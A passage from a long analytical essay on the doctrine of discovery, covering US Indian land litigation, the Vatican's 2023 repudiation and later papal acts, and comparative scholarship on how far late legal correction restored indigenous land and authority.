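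The potential cost probably influenced the outcome too. In an earlier case, interest had raised a $3 million claim to $17 million, and the government had warned that similar pending claims totalled $9 billion. Reed wanted to leave "Indian gratuities" to Congress. The three dissenters thought Congress had already recognised the Tlingit's rights in an 1884 statute. They did not challenge the general rule.

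The High Court of Australia rejected similar reasoning in *Yunupingu* (2025), but *Tee-Hit-Ton* remains law in the United States.

### The Oneidas buy back their land

The Oneida Nation once held about six million acres in what is now central New York. In 1788 it ceded most of this to the state and kept a reservation of about 300,000 acres, which the United States guaranteed in a 1794 treaty. The federal Nonintercourse Act of 1790 barred sales of tribal land without federal approval, but New York kept buying reservation land anyway. George Washington's administration objected, but federal agents later helped move the Oneidas west. By 1920, those who remained in New York held 32 acres.

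In 1970 the Oneidas sued two counties for two years' rent on 872 acres. The lower courts dismissed the case because they found no claim under federal law, but the Supreme Court revived it in 1974 and ruled in 1985 that the Oneidas could recover damages for land New York had bought unlawfully in 1795. In 2002 a judge set the damages at $15,994 from one county and $18,970 from the other, plus interest.

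By then the Oneidas had started buying land back with the profits from their casino, according to *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York*, an essay on the website Doctrine of Discovery, which campaigns against the doctrine. In 1997 and 1998 they bought several parcels in the small city of Sherrill from willing sellers. They ran a petrol station, a convenience store and a textile business there, and refused to pay the city's property tax. They argued that they had never lost their Indian title to the old reservation, so buying the freehold reunited the two titles and made the land tribal territory again. The city began proceedings to evict them, but two federal courts ruled for the Oneidas.

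In *City of Sherrill, New York v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the city. In the first footnote of the Court's opinion, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that, under the doctrine of discovery, title to the land that Indians occupied when the colonists arrived "became vested in the sovereign", meaning first the European discoverer and later the states and the United States. She quoted the doctrine from the Court's earlier Oneida decisions as settled law, without defending or criticising it.

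The footnote made the case notorious, but the result does not depend on it. The Oneidas had bought the freehold, so nobody disputed that they owned the land. They wanted authority over it, and Ginsburg held that they had waited too long to get that authority back by buying land. She drew on three older rules:

- **Laches.** A court may refuse a remedy to someone who delayed while other people reasonably relied on things as they were.
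- **Acquiescence.** If one American state lets another govern a piece of land for long enough, it loses its claim, even if the border was originally drawn in the wrong place.
- **Impossibility.** In 1926 the Court had thought it impossible to return land to the Yankton Sioux, because innocent buyers now held large parts of it.

Ginsburg emphasised that New York had governed the area for two hundred years and that over 99 per cent of residents there were not Indian. She argued that exempting scattered parcels would create a "checkerboard" of state and tribal authority, and she feared that the tribe would next claim to be exempt from zoning rules.

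The concern about a checkerboard is reasonable, but the three rules fit the Oneidas badly. States can sue each other in the Supreme Court, but as late as the 1970s the lower courts had told the Oneidas that they had no federal case. The Oneidas had been seeking compensation from the United States since 1951. Ginsburg counted this against them because for generations they had complained mainly about the federal government rather than New York. But the federal government had promised to protect the reservation. Returning the land was clearly not impossible, since the Oneidas had already bought it.

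Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, objected that the Court had done what only Congress may do. He read the precedents to mean that a reservation lasts until Congress ends it, and that a tribe owes no state or local tax on its reservation land unless Congress clearly says so. Because the Court had assumed that the reservation still existed, he thought the land was plainly exempt. He also pointed out that the city had not properly raised the defence of delay, and he thought the fear about zoning was exaggerated because the state's interest in zoning would probably prevail.

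In 1985 Stevens had wanted to dismiss the Oneidas' claim for damages because it was nearly two centuries late, and Ginsburg reminded him of this. He answered that it was "perverse" to let delay defeat a tax immunity but not a claim for damages. The Oneidas had bought their land peacefully on the open market, and he thought tax immunity was the least disruptive of tribal rights.

Ginsburg left the Oneidas another route, a 1934 statute that lets the federal government take land into trust for a tribe after considering the effect on local governments. Trust land is exempt from state and local tax. In 2013 the Oneidas settled with the state and the counties, agreeing to a limit on their trust land, and in 2014 the government took about 13,000 acres into trust. This gave the Oneidas much of what the Court had refused them.

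### The Cayugas lose a money award

Three months after *Sherrill*, judges relied on it to cancel one of the largest awards an American tribe had ever won for its land. New York had bought nearly all of the Cayuga Nation's 64,015-acre reservation in 1795 for $1,800 a year, and the last three square miles in 1807 for $4,800. The federal government ratified neither purchase. The Cayugas sued in 1980, asking for possession of the land and two centuries of rent.

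Judge Neal McCurn ruled that the purchases were invalid. In 1999 he refused to evict anyone, and he then held the trial on damages against the state alone. A jury valued the land at $35 million and the lost rent at $3.5 million, and subtracted about $1.6 million that the state had already paid. To set the interest, McCurn started from a government expert's estimate of $529 million and cut it by 60 per cent, partly because so much time had passed. The final award was $247.9 million.

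In *Cayuga Indian Nation of New York v. Pataki* (2005), two of the three judges on a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the Cayugas' damages award. Judge José Cabranes read *Sherrill* as allowing a defence of delay against "disruptive" Indian land claims in general. The Cayugas had asked for land where tens of thousands of people lived, and he considered that claim disruptive whatever remedy they eventually received. Because damages for trespass depend on a right to possess the land, the claim for rent failed as well. The United States had joined the case on the Cayugas' side, and Cabranes applied the defence against it too, although he recognised that delay is traditionally no defence against the federal government.

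Ginsburg had expressly left the 1985 ruling on damages undisturbed. In her partial dissent in *Cayuga Indian Nation of New York v. Pataki*, Judge Janet Hall accepted that *Sherrill* ruled out eviction but disagreed that it ruled out damages. She was right. McCurn had already refused to evict anyone, and the state, which had made the unlawful purchases, would have paid the damages. He had also reduced the interest to account for the passage of time.

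In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the Court refused in 2006. Judges later dismissed the Onondaga Nation's land suit on similar grounds. They also rejected the money claims over the rest of the Oneida reservation. The Oneida Indian Nation of New York petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that this ruling contradicted both the 1985 decision and *Sherrill*, but the Court refused that petition too.

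The decision also weakened tribes that were trying to negotiate, because a state has little reason to pay for a claim that a judge is bound to dismiss. New York's governor, George Pataki, had offered several tribes casinos in the Catskill mountains if they dropped their land suits. He said the ruling would affect future deals, according to *Appeals court dismisses land claim in favor of state* (2005), a report by the news site Indianz.com. The National Congress of American Indians told the Supreme Court that the ruling might end any prospect of negotiated settlements between states and tribes.

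### Delay and late correction

If other courts had followed these decisions, few of the corrections in Australia and Canada could have happened. The Meriam sued 103 years after Britain annexed their islands, and the Cowichan could not have won if Justice Young had accepted delay as a defence.

There are good reasons to limit old claims, since witnesses die and people buy houses and build towns in good faith. But the limit should depend on how much a remedy would harm people who did nothing wrong. American judges refused to evict the residents of a county, which would have done them great harm, but they also refused a tax exemption for a petrol station, which would have cost its neighbours a little, and a payment by the state, which would have cost each taxpayer very little.

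The delay rule also benefits the party that caused the delay. Ginsburg counted it against the Oneidas that most of them had lived elsewhere since the mid-nineteenth century, though federal policy had pressed them to leave. A government's defence therefore grows stronger the more completely it removes a people and fills their land with settlers. Australia's continuity rule likewise counted the effects of dispossession against the Yorta Yorta.

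### Payments from Congress

Most of the money tribes have received for lost land came from a 1946 act of Congress that created the Indian Claims Commission. This tribunal could award compensation even for title that Congress had never recognised. Reed cited the statute in *Tee-Hit-Ton* as proof that Americans paid "as a matter of grace, not because of legal liability". The Commission had awarded about $818 million by the time it closed in 1978.

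The Indian Claims Commission could not return land. It generally valued land at the date of the taking and added no interest unless a treaty or statute had recognised the tribe's title, and it could deduct some of what the government had spent on the tribe. A settlement over most of California came to less than 50 cents an acre. Tribes had five years to file, and a final award ended the claim for good. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the Western Shoshone had been paid for their land when the government put $26 million into an account it held for them as trustee, even though they had refused the money.

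The best-known refusal is over the Black Hills of South Dakota. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), the United States promised the Sioux permanent possession of the hills and agreed that no cession would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. In 1877 Congress took the hills, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. In *United States v Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that this was a taking of property, and upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877, about $105 million in all.

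Unlike the Tee-Hit-Tons, who could claim nothing, the Sioux could claim interest because a treaty recognised their title. The doctrine of discovery was equally valid law in both cases, and the treaty entitled the Sioux only to money. When the Oglala Sioux sued for the hills themselves, federal judges held that the Commission had been their only remedy. The Sioux tribes have refused the award ever since, because they regard taking it as selling the hills. The government invests the fund, which press reports in the early 2020s put at around $2 billion. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning the federal land in the hills, apart from Mount Rushmore and some other sites, but Congress never passed his bill.

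### Land returned and authority confirmed

Congress has sometimes returned land. In 1970 it gave 48,000 acres around Blue Lake, a sacred site in New Mexico, back to Taos Pueblo, which had turned down money for it. The largest transfer came a year later in Alaska. Oil companies wanted a pipeline from the Arctic coast, and unresolved Native claims were blocking it. Congress gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres, roughly an eighth of the state, and $962.5 million. In exchange, it extinguished all remaining Indian title in Alaska, along with the hunting and fishing rights that went with it. The land went to companies with Native shareholders, not to tribal governments. Sixteen years after *Tee-Hit-Ton*, the Tlingit and other Alaska Natives gained far more from Congress than they would have by winning that case.

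The Passamaquoddy and Penobscot of Maine relied on the Nonintercourse Act of 1790, as the Oneidas and the Cayugas did. In 1975 a federal appeal court ruled that the Act protected them, which put the title to much of the state in doubt. In 1980 Congress settled their claims for $81.5 million, most of it for buying land. They settled before delay became a reliable defence. The Cayugas sued in 1980, but their case was still going when the Supreme Court decided *Sherrill*.

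Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, of sexual offences against a child. In *McGirt v Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the state had no power to try him, because the crimes took place on a reservation that the United States had promised the Creek Nation in the 1830s. Congress had broken up the Creeks' shared landholding around 1900 and let most of the land pass to others, but it had never ended the reservation, which includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the ruling to other tribes, so reservations now cover most of the eastern half of the state, though the rulings did not change who owns the land.

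Oklahoma had ignored the Creek reservation for over a century. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that unlawful acts do not change the law, even if officials carry them out "long enough and with sufficient vigor". This is close to Stevens's argument in *Sherrill*, and Ginsburg joined Gorsuch's opinion. The two decisions are formally compatible, because McGirt was defending himself against a prosecution and no tribe was asking to take authority back from a city. Gorsuch also mentioned laches as a defence that might protect people who had relied on the old view. But it is hard to see why two centuries of state government should decide the matter in New York if a century of it did not in Oklahoma.

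The Court soon narrowed *McGirt*'s effect. In *Oklahoma v Castro-Huerta* (2022), after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ginsburg, it held by five votes to four that states may prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on a reservation. Most lawyers had thought only the federal government could do so. The ruling left the reservations in place but gave the state a larger share of authority over them.

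### Whether rejecting discovery would change much

For eastern tribes, the delay rule is now a bigger obstacle than *Johnson*. If the Supreme Court overruled *Johnson* and changed nothing else, the delay rule would still defeat most claims to land lost in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the Indian Claims Commission's deadline and final awards would defeat many of the rest. If the courts had rejected only the delay rule, the Cayugas might well have collected their $247.9 million, even with *Johnson* still in force.

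The doctrine itself still does some harm. Under *Tee-Hit-Ton*, a people whose title is not recognized by treaty or statute has no right to payment when the government takes its land. Discovery also limits tribes' authority. In *Oliphant v Suquamish Indian Tribe* (1978), the Supreme Court held that tribes cannot prosecute non-Indians without permission from Congress, and quoted Marshall's remark in *Johnson* that discovery had necessarily diminished tribes' sovereignty. A court that rejected the doctrine would need other grounds for both rules.

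Most of what tribes have recovered came from treaties, statutes and the bargaining power these gave them. Tribes have regained more governing authority than *Mabo* brought Aboriginal Australians, since many run their own courts and police and collect their own taxes. But these gains are less secure than Aboriginal title in Canada, which the constitution protects. The US Supreme Court has held since 1903 that Congress can break an Indian treaty by passing a later law, and Gorsuch accepted in *McGirt* that Congress could still end the Creek reservation if it said so clearly.

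Gorsuch has since attacked the basis of that power. In November 2025, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, he urged the Court to hear *Veneno v United States* and reconsider an 1886 decision that helped give Congress almost unlimited authority over tribes' internal affairs. The other justices declined to take the case. It was about a criminal prosecution, so *Johnson*'s rule on land would have survived even if he had persuaded them.

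## The Vatican's statement of 2023

On 30 March 2023 two Vatican departments announced that the Catholic Church repudiates the doctrine of discovery, which the US Supreme Court had cited as law in 2005. The Vatican has no power over land law in the Americas or Australia, so the announcement could not give anyone land back. Indigenous campaigners had still wanted it, because fifteenth-century popes had given Portugal and Spain religious permission to take other peoples' countries. Pope Francis did not rescind the papal bulls that gave this permission, as many of them had also wanted.

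### How the demand grew

Steven Newcomb, a Shawnee-Lenape scholar, helped start a campaign in 1992, five centuries after Columbus's first voyage, to have the pope revoke *Inter Caetera*, the 1493 bull on Spain's claims. Protestant churches acted long before the Vatican did. The Episcopal Church, the American branch of Anglicanism, repudiated the doctrine in 2009, and the Anglican Church of Canada followed in 2010. Both were tied to the doctrine through the English Crown, since Henry VII had licensed John Cabot in 1496 to take possession of lands unknown to Christians. The World Council of Churches, whose members are mostly Protestant and Orthodox, denounced the doctrine in 2012. Christianity Today's *Evangelical Covenant Church Rebukes Doctrine Justifying Colonization of Native Land* (2021) reports that 84 per cent of that church's delegates voted for repudiation. These churches risked less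 than Rome because none of their leaders had issued the bulls.

In Canada the demand for repudiation came out of an inquiry into residential schools, where churches and the government had taken indigenous children from their families to assimilate them. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission published 94 calls to action in 2015. In Call 46, as the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation recounts, it asked the churches and the government to repudiate discovery and to reform the laws and policies that still relied on it. In Call 47 it asked the same of every level of government, and in Call 49 it asked all religious denominations that had not yet repudiated discovery to do so. Wilton Littlechild, one of the three commissioners, later said that witnesses had repeatedly named discovery as the root of both their communities' loss of land and the schools, according to Wooden (2026), in *Indigenous,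 Church leaders hold ‘knowledge-sharing’ meeting on ‘Doctrine of Discovery’*.

In 2016, Canada's Catholic bishops and other Catholic bodies rejected both the doctrine of discovery and terra nullius. They said that the rule giving land to whoever took it first could not apply where indigenous peoples already lived. But the bishops could not speak for the pope, whose predecessors had issued the bulls.

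Francis went to Canada in July 2022 to apologise for the schools. On 28 July, during his Mass at the shrine of Sainte-Anne-de-Beaupré in Quebec, two indigenous women unfurled a banner before the altar that read "Rescind the Doctrine". Associated Press' *El Vaticano repudia la doctrina colonial del descubrimiento* reports that attendants escorted them away, the Mass went on, and the women then hung the banner from a railing outside. The Vatican responded eight months later, while Francis was in hospital with a respiratory infection.

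### What the two departments wrote

The Holy See Press Office's *Joint Statement of the Dicasteries for Culture and Education* (2023) has nine short paragraphs. The other dicastery, or Vatican ministry, involved was the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development.

The first three paragraphs of the statement say in general terms that popes have condemned violence against indigenous peoples, that some clergy died defending them, and that "many Christians" did evil to them. The fourth acknowledges the suffering caused by the taking of land and by forced assimilation, which the statement attributes to "the governmental authorities of the time". It does not mention that Catholic orders ran most of Canada's residential schools.

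The statement's fifth paragraph defines the doctrine. According to this paragraph, colonial powers debated discovery "from the sixteenth century onward", and nineteenth-century courts turned it into the exclusive right over indigenous land that Marshall described in *Johnson v M'Intosh*. The paragraph mentions the three bulls, of 1452, 1455 and 1493, only as documents in which "certain scholars" have found the doctrine's basis. All three predate the sixteenth century, so this account places the doctrine's origin after the bulls.

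The sixth paragraph, the most important, denies that the doctrine of discovery is part of Catholic teaching and maintains that the bulls have never been considered expressions of the faith. It concedes that they "did not adequately reflect the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples". It adds that competing colonial powers manipulated their contents to justify immoral acts, sometimes without opposition from church authorities, and that it is right to recognise these errors and ask for pardon.

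The claim about teaching is defensible, because popes used bulls for appointments and grants as well as for doctrine. But in *Inter Caetera*, Alexander VI made his grant to Spain "by the authority of Almighty God", which he claimed to hold as Saint Peter's successor.

The claim about manipulation is much weaker, because a king could conquer an African town under the bull *Dum Diversas* (1452) without distorting it. In it, Nicholas V allowed the king of Portugal "to invade, conquer, fight and subjugate" non-Christians, to take their possessions, including land, and "to reduce their persons to perpetual slavery". The Los Angeles Times' *Pope makes historic apology for Vatican's role in legitimizing slavery* (2026) quotes these words and cites the Jesuit historian Christopher Kellerman, who found that popes confirmed or renewed the permissions in 1456, 1481 and 1514.

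In the seventh paragraph of the statement, the Vatican repudiated "those concepts that fail to recognize the inherent human rights of indigenous peoples", including the "legal and political" doctrine of discovery. This is more specific than the UN Declaration, which does not name the doctrine. But the General Assembly called doctrines of superiority legally invalid, while the Vatican did not comment on whether any title based on discovery is valid. It also did not mention terra nullius, although the Canadian bishops had. In the last paragraph, it supported the principles of the UN Declaration.

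The Vatican offered no land or money with the statement, although Catholic bodies own a good deal of land in formerly colonised countries and have sometimes given some up. In 2017, American Jesuits agreed to return about 500 acres in South Dakota to the Rosebud Sioux. The US government had given the church that land for its missions in the 1880s.

### *Sublimis Deus*

The statement's main evidence that the Church had taught something better is *Sublimis Deus*, which Paul III issued in 1537. The statement quotes it at length in its eighth paragraph. Paul declared that the Indians, and any other people Christians might later discover, were "by no means to be deprived" of their freedom or belongings, even if they were not Christian. Nobody was to enslave them, and anything done to the contrary would be void.

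Paul's rule protects everyone, including the peoples whom later jurists ranked too low to own anything, because it does not depend on whether a people farmed its land or had a recognisable government. If European states had followed it, the High Court of Australia would have had no contrary rule to overturn in *Mabo*.

But *Sublimis Deus* is about liberty and property, and Paul did not question Spain's right to rule, so a people could keep its land under the bull and still lose its independence. Paul also failed to enforce even the part about liberty. He had issued a companion letter threatening enslavers with excommunication, but Emperor Charles V, who ruled Spain and its colonies, objected, and Paul annulled the letter in 1538. The annulment certainly removed the penalty, but historians disagree about whether it affected the bull itself.

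### Whether the pope should rescind the bulls

Vatican officials argue that there is nothing left to rescind. In 2010 the Holy See's mission told the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues that the Treaty of Tordesillas had abrogated *Inter Caetera* in 1494 and *Sublimis Deus* had done so again. When the statement came out in 2023, Cardinal Michael Czerny, the Canadian Jesuit who heads the development dicastery, called the bulls ad hoc political acts that people were mistaking for teaching. He thought solemnly repudiating a political act would cause more confusion than clarity. A release from the Vatican's communications office, reproduced in Salt + Light Media's *Church defends Indigenous peoples* (2023), also describes the bulls as political.

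The historical part of this argument is weak. At Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal moved Alexander's line further west but kept the principle that two Christian crowns could divide the rest of the world. Pope Julius II approved the new line in 1506, and Leo X renewed Portugal's permissions in 1514. *Sublimis Deus* is a stronger candidate for a revocation, since it contradicts the earlier bulls on liberty and property, but Paul did not name them. The Associated Press noted in 2023 that the Vatican offered no evidence that the three bulls had been formally rescinded, though its officials had often said they had been.

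The worry about confusion is more reasonable. A pope who revokes a document in 2026 seems to admit that it was in force in 2025. He could avoid this by declaring that the bulls never gave anyone a right to inhabited land. The Church has also undone old acts that no longer had any effect. In 1965 Paul VI and the Patriarch of Constantinople jointly consigned to oblivion the excommunications that their predecessors' representatives had exchanged in 1054, and nobody seems to have concluded that these had been in force until then. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the culture dicastery, introduced the 2023 statement with a line from Francis that people cannot progress without "an honest and unclouded memory" (Mendonça (2023), in *Cardinal Tolentino*). That seems a good reason to address the bulls by name.

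Rescinding the papal bulls would still have very little legal effect. No government now claims its territory under a papal grant, and Marshall relied on one only in passing. He wrote in *Johnson* that Spain "did not rest her title solely on the grant of the Pope", and he traced the English claim to Cabot's licence. According to Wooden's summary of a meeting in Edmonton in May 2026, Douglas Lind, a professor at Virginia Tech, argued that the papal theory of discovery was one of several, and not the most influential, because colonising states did not want a pope limiting what they could take. Sarah Augustine, a Pueblo descendant who directs the Coalition to Dismantle the Doctrine of Discovery, replied that these distinctions make no difference to the peoples whom Europeans subjugated.

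Lind's history shows that revoking *Inter Caetera* would give lawyers little to use against *Johnson*. But campaigners were also asking the Church to admit what it had done, and an institution can owe that admission even if others did more of the damage.

### Who is to blame, and who has to act

Robert Miller, an Eastern Shawnee law professor, thinks the statement shifts the blame to colonial governments and repudiates very little. The text supports his first point. It defines discovery as something that courts made, attributes assimilation to governments, and describes the popes' words as material that others misused. His second point is a little harsh, because the Church did repudiate the rule by name, in the form American courts apply, which no American court has done.

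Phil Fontaine, a former national chief of Canada's Assembly of First Nations who had met Francis in Rome, was much more positive. He thought the Church had done what it said it would, and that it was now up to governments to act, above all in the United States, where the doctrine of discovery is part of the law. Francisco Calí Tzay, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, also welcomed the statement and urged states to repudiate the doctrine and review the laws and judgments that depend on it. On this view, governments can no longer use the Church's position to excuse the doctrine.

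Governments were not relying much on that excuse. American judges cite *Johnson* and the cases that followed it, and Canada's parliament had rejected discovery in a preamble two years before the Vatican did. But Fontaine was right that the power lies with governments, and the Vatican's statement may embarrass some of them by leaving them to defend the doctrine without the Church.

Some Catholics thought the Vatican had gone too far. Daily Compass' *Doctrine of Discovery* (2023) objected that not all cultures are equal, and that the statement contradicted John Paul II and Benedict XVI on the relationship between the Church and culture. The objection was presumably to the sixth paragraph, which quotes Francis's rejection of the idea "that one culture is superior to others". But the repudiation only requires denying that cultural superiority entitles anyone to another people's land, and a person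 who thinks one culture better than another in some respect can still deny that.

No prominent judgment or statute since 2023 appears to rely on the Vatican's statement. Judges have little reason to use it, since it has no legal force and contains no legal argument they could adopt.

### Pope Leo XIV

Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, has gone further than the 2023 statement in acknowledging the popes' own role, but only over slavery. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) of 25 May 2026 mainly about artificial intelligence, he wrote that the Holy See had intervened several times, at the request of sovereigns, "to regulate and legitimize forms of subjugation", including the enslavement of "infidels". He asked for pardon in the name of the Church, in a paragraph reproduced in *The apology and thank you in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ (full quotes)* (Hattrup, 2026).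 According to the Los Angeles Times, no earlier pope had publicly acknowledged this role.

His account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement. If popes legitimised subjugation when kings asked them to, the kings had no need to manipulate the papal documents. Leo also wrote that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was incompatible with human dignity, and he named Leo XIII, in 1888, as the first pope to condemn it explicitly. He evidently does not think that *Sublimis Deus*, which forbade the enslavement of Indians in 1537, settled the matter.

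The sentences of *Dum Diversas* that permitted slavery also permitted the taking of land. Leo apologised for the slavery but did not rescind the bulls. The day after he published the encyclical, about forty people, half of them indigenous leaders and scholars, gathered in Edmonton for the meeting at which Lind and Augustine spoke. The bishops had planned it since the 2023 statement, according to the Canadian Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Knowledge-Sharing Symposium on the Doctrine of Discovery* (2026). Newcomb, who had first campaigned for the revocation of *Inter Caetera* thirty-four years earlier, repeatedly asked Leo to revoke it. The participants agreed to keep meeting.

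### The objects from the Vatican's collection

On 15 November 2025 Leo handed over 62 indigenous objects from the Vatican Museums, among them an Inuit kayak. Missionaries had sent them to Rome between 1923 and 1925 for an exhibition that Pius XI organised. Indigenous delegates saw some of the collection when they visited Francis in 2022 and asked for its return. The Holy See Press Office's *Joint Statement of the Holy See and the Canadian Conference* (2025) presents the handover as the end of a journey that included the 2023 statement on discovery, so the handover is the closest that statement has come to a material result.

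Leo gave the objects to Canada's Catholic bishops, not to the peoples who had made them, and the Vatican called them a gift. Aleteia's *Holy See has returned 62 Indigenous artifacts to Canada* (2025) notes that this was not the restitution some indigenous representatives had requested. A gift implies that the Vatican owned the objects, whereas restitution would have admitted that they belonged to somebody else. The Vatican maintains that the objects were presents to Pius XI. Historians and indigenous groups doubt that people could give freely to missionaries who were helping the government suppress their culture, when Canadian law banned the potlatch, a ceremony of the Pacific coast, and officials confiscated the regalia (Castanet's *Pope returns 62 artifacts to Indigenous peoples from Canada*). If the Vatican had accepted that argument for these 62 objects, it would have had difficulty rejecting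 it for the rest of the collection.

The bishops promised to pass everything on to national indigenous organisations, and did so quickly. The crates reached Montreal in December. By 10 March 2026, when First Nations leaders unpacked the last of them at the Canadian Museum of History, they had traced some pieces to particular places, including a birch-bark sap collector from Akwesasne and a bowl and spoon from Manitoulin Island. Linda Debassige, grand chief of the Anishinabek Nation, found her uncle's name cut into the bowl and spoon, according to CityNews' *First Nations leaders unveil more items repatriated from the Vatican* (2026). Nobody yet knew which communities had made the contents of two other crates, which included a loom, a bow and arrow and a child's hide jacket. Fort Frances Times' *Sacred belongings make the long journey home from Vatican vaults* reports that the museum is looking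 after such pieces while researchers and indigenous experts try to identify their communities, and that many more indigenous objects remain in Rome.

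## How much late correction restored, and what made it possible

The Vatican took the longest to reject the doctrine of discovery and returned almost nothing, but a shorter delay did not generally mean that more was returned. Each delay below is the number of years between the original claim to the territory and an official body's rejection of the basis for that claim.

| Case | Years | Who corrected it | What they rejected | Land | Governing authority | Money | Power to refuse |
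|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Sahara | 91 (1884–1975) | International Court of Justice | The idea that it had been terra nullius | None | None | None | Some, through self-determination |
| Murray Islands | 113 (1879–1992) | High Court of Australia | Crown ownership of all land | Nearly all of Mer | None | None | Over who enters, not over mines |
| Rest of Australia | 204 (1788–1992) | High Court, then parliament | Crown ownership of all land | Native title over about 46% of the country, a third of it exclusive | None from native title | A$2.5 million at Timber Creek; A$150 million for the Yindjibarndi, under appeal | A right to negotiate |
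| Indigenous peoples under the UN Declaration | Varies (to 2007) | UN General Assembly | Doctrines of superiority | None directly | None directly | None directly | Consultation aimed at consent, not binding |
| Canada | 168 (1846–2014) | Supreme Court of Canada | Terra nullius, and a test limiting title to intensively used sites | 1,960 km² by judgment, about 10,000 km² by agreement with the Haida | Limited, unless negotiated | None from the title judgments | Consent, unless the government can justify going ahead |
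| United States | Uncorrected 203 years after *Johnson* | Nobody | Nothing | Some by statute, including 44 million acres in Alaska | Courts, police and taxes for many tribes | About $818 million from the Indian Claims Commission | None against Congress |
| Vatican | 530 (1493–2023) | Two Vatican departments | Discovery, as no part of Catholic teaching | None; 62 museum objects | None | None | None |

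Courts have been much better at protecting land that a people still occupied than at returning land they had lost. The Meriam had never left the Murray Islands, although their case looks like the fullest return of land. Britain had taken the islands largely in law only, and the High Court stopped Queensland from dispossessing the Meriam in practice. Much of the native title on the mainland likewise covers country where Aboriginal people had stayed.

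The United States kept the doctrine of discovery but left its tribes with the most power to govern. In *Unraveling the International Law of Colonialism*, Robert Miller and Harry Hobbs (2023) point out that the US Constitution has treated Indian nations as governments since 1787. They think the United States may be the only country that recognises indigenous sovereignty, but this is somewhat overstated, since Canada accepted an inherent right to self-government in 1995. They also note that indigenous Americans hold far less land than indigenous Australians. At least in these two countries, rejecting the doctrine therefore did more to restore indigenous land than indigenous authority.

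### Regret as a reason to change the law

Australian judges adopted native title after two centuries without it, and in *The Jurisprudence of Regret*, the legal scholar Jeremy Webber (1995) thinks the usual explanations are incomplete. One is that the old cases misread the common law, but that doesn't explain why judges corrected them so late. Another is that equality required the change, but opponents of native title also appealed to equality. They argued that all Australians should have the same rights, and most cannot hold native title.

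Webber contrasts Australia with North America, where he thinks Indian title grew out of practical compromise. All the eastern colonies except New Netherland at first claimed to own all the land their charters covered, including Indian villages and fields. But neither side could get rid of the other without great harm to itself, and both wanted the fur trade. Colonists began buying land to avoid fighting, and governments then banned settlement on unpurchased land. Britain wrote the practice into the Royal Proclamation of 1763. A research paper from the Parliament of Australia links these purchases to the view that the Indians were independent nations with their own laws. On Webber's account, the colonists adopted that view out of necessity. Australian colonists were under much less pressure to bargain and developed no such practice.

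Webber grounds Australian native title in regret, an idea he takes from the philosopher Gerald Postema. A community may keep an old commitment out of loyalty to it, but it may also recognise that it went badly wrong, in a way that still shapes the community, and change course. This kind of regret does not require personal guilt or complete restitution. Webber finds it expressed most openly in the judgment of Deane and Gaudron, who called the dispossession a "national legacy of unutterable shame".

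He finds it in Brennan's judgment too, though he thinks Brennan put the point about equality badly. Equality is compatible with judges asking how a people organised its land, since native title depends on that, but not with their keeping a rule that rests on a false and contemptuous answer.

Webber also explains why judges acted before most politicians did. Judges have to justify each decision by earlier ones, so they can't treat dispossession as something past, the way politicians can. In *Mabo* the judges had to apply the old cases or overrule them, and applying them would have dispossessed the Meriam in 1992.

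This explains *Mabo* well, but American judges also reason from earlier decisions, and in *Sherrill* they repeated the doctrine of discovery from their own past opinions. The method can therefore preserve an old wrong as easily as expose one. Regret does not reliably lead to restitution either. The Vatican wrote of asking pardon but gave up no land, while Congress settled with Alaska Natives largely because oil companies wanted a pipeline.

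In *From a jurisprudence of regret to a regretful jurisprudence*, Alexander Reilly criticises the High Court for not developing native title in line with the principles of justice behind *Mabo*. The cases up to 2002 support his criticism, although the Court returned to those principles in *Yunupingu* (2025). Webber had already seen that judges can tell from their regret which rule to abandon, but not how generous the new one should be. He also thought some people's lives had changed so much that a court could no longer restore their title. They might need money to buy new land, but judges could not order such funding.

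### Recognition on the state's terms

Irene Watson, a legal scholar from the Tanganekald and Meintangk peoples of South Australia, thinks *Mabo* mostly strengthened the state. In *The Future Is Our Past* (2012), she argues that although the judges rejected terra nullius, the Australian state still depends on it because Aboriginal peoples never agreed to British rule.

Her example is a series of killings on both sides of the frontier near the Coorong lagoon in 1840. Colonists hanged two Tanganekald men without trial. Justice Cooper of the colony's Supreme Court held that he could not try such people under English law because they had never submitted to British rule. Yet the Tanganekald had counted as British subjects when the Crown claimed their land. Their numbers fell sharply within a few years.

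Watson wants the state to prove how it gained authority over people who never gave up their own. She follows Miguel Alfonso Martínez, who argued in a 1999 study for the UN that lawyers should presume indigenous nations keep their status until someone proves otherwise. Australian native title law instead puts the burden of proof on the claimants. Watson (2015), in *Aboriginal Peoples, Colonialism and International Law*, adds that native title law recognises a people's relationship with its land but also allows that relationship to be extinguished. In Aboriginal law as she describes it, nobody can extinguish the relationship, and the people cannot sign away their responsibility for the land.

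Glen Coulthard, a political theorist and a member of the Dene people of northern Canada, makes a related argument about negotiated agreements in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014). He begins with the White Paper of 1969, in which the Canadian government proposed to abolish Indians' separate legal status. First Nations organised against the plan, and the government shelved it in March 1971. *Calder* followed, along with protests against a gas pipeline through Dene country and a hydroelectric project on Cree land. In 1973 the government agreed to negotiate land claims, which it had refused to recognise for 52 years.

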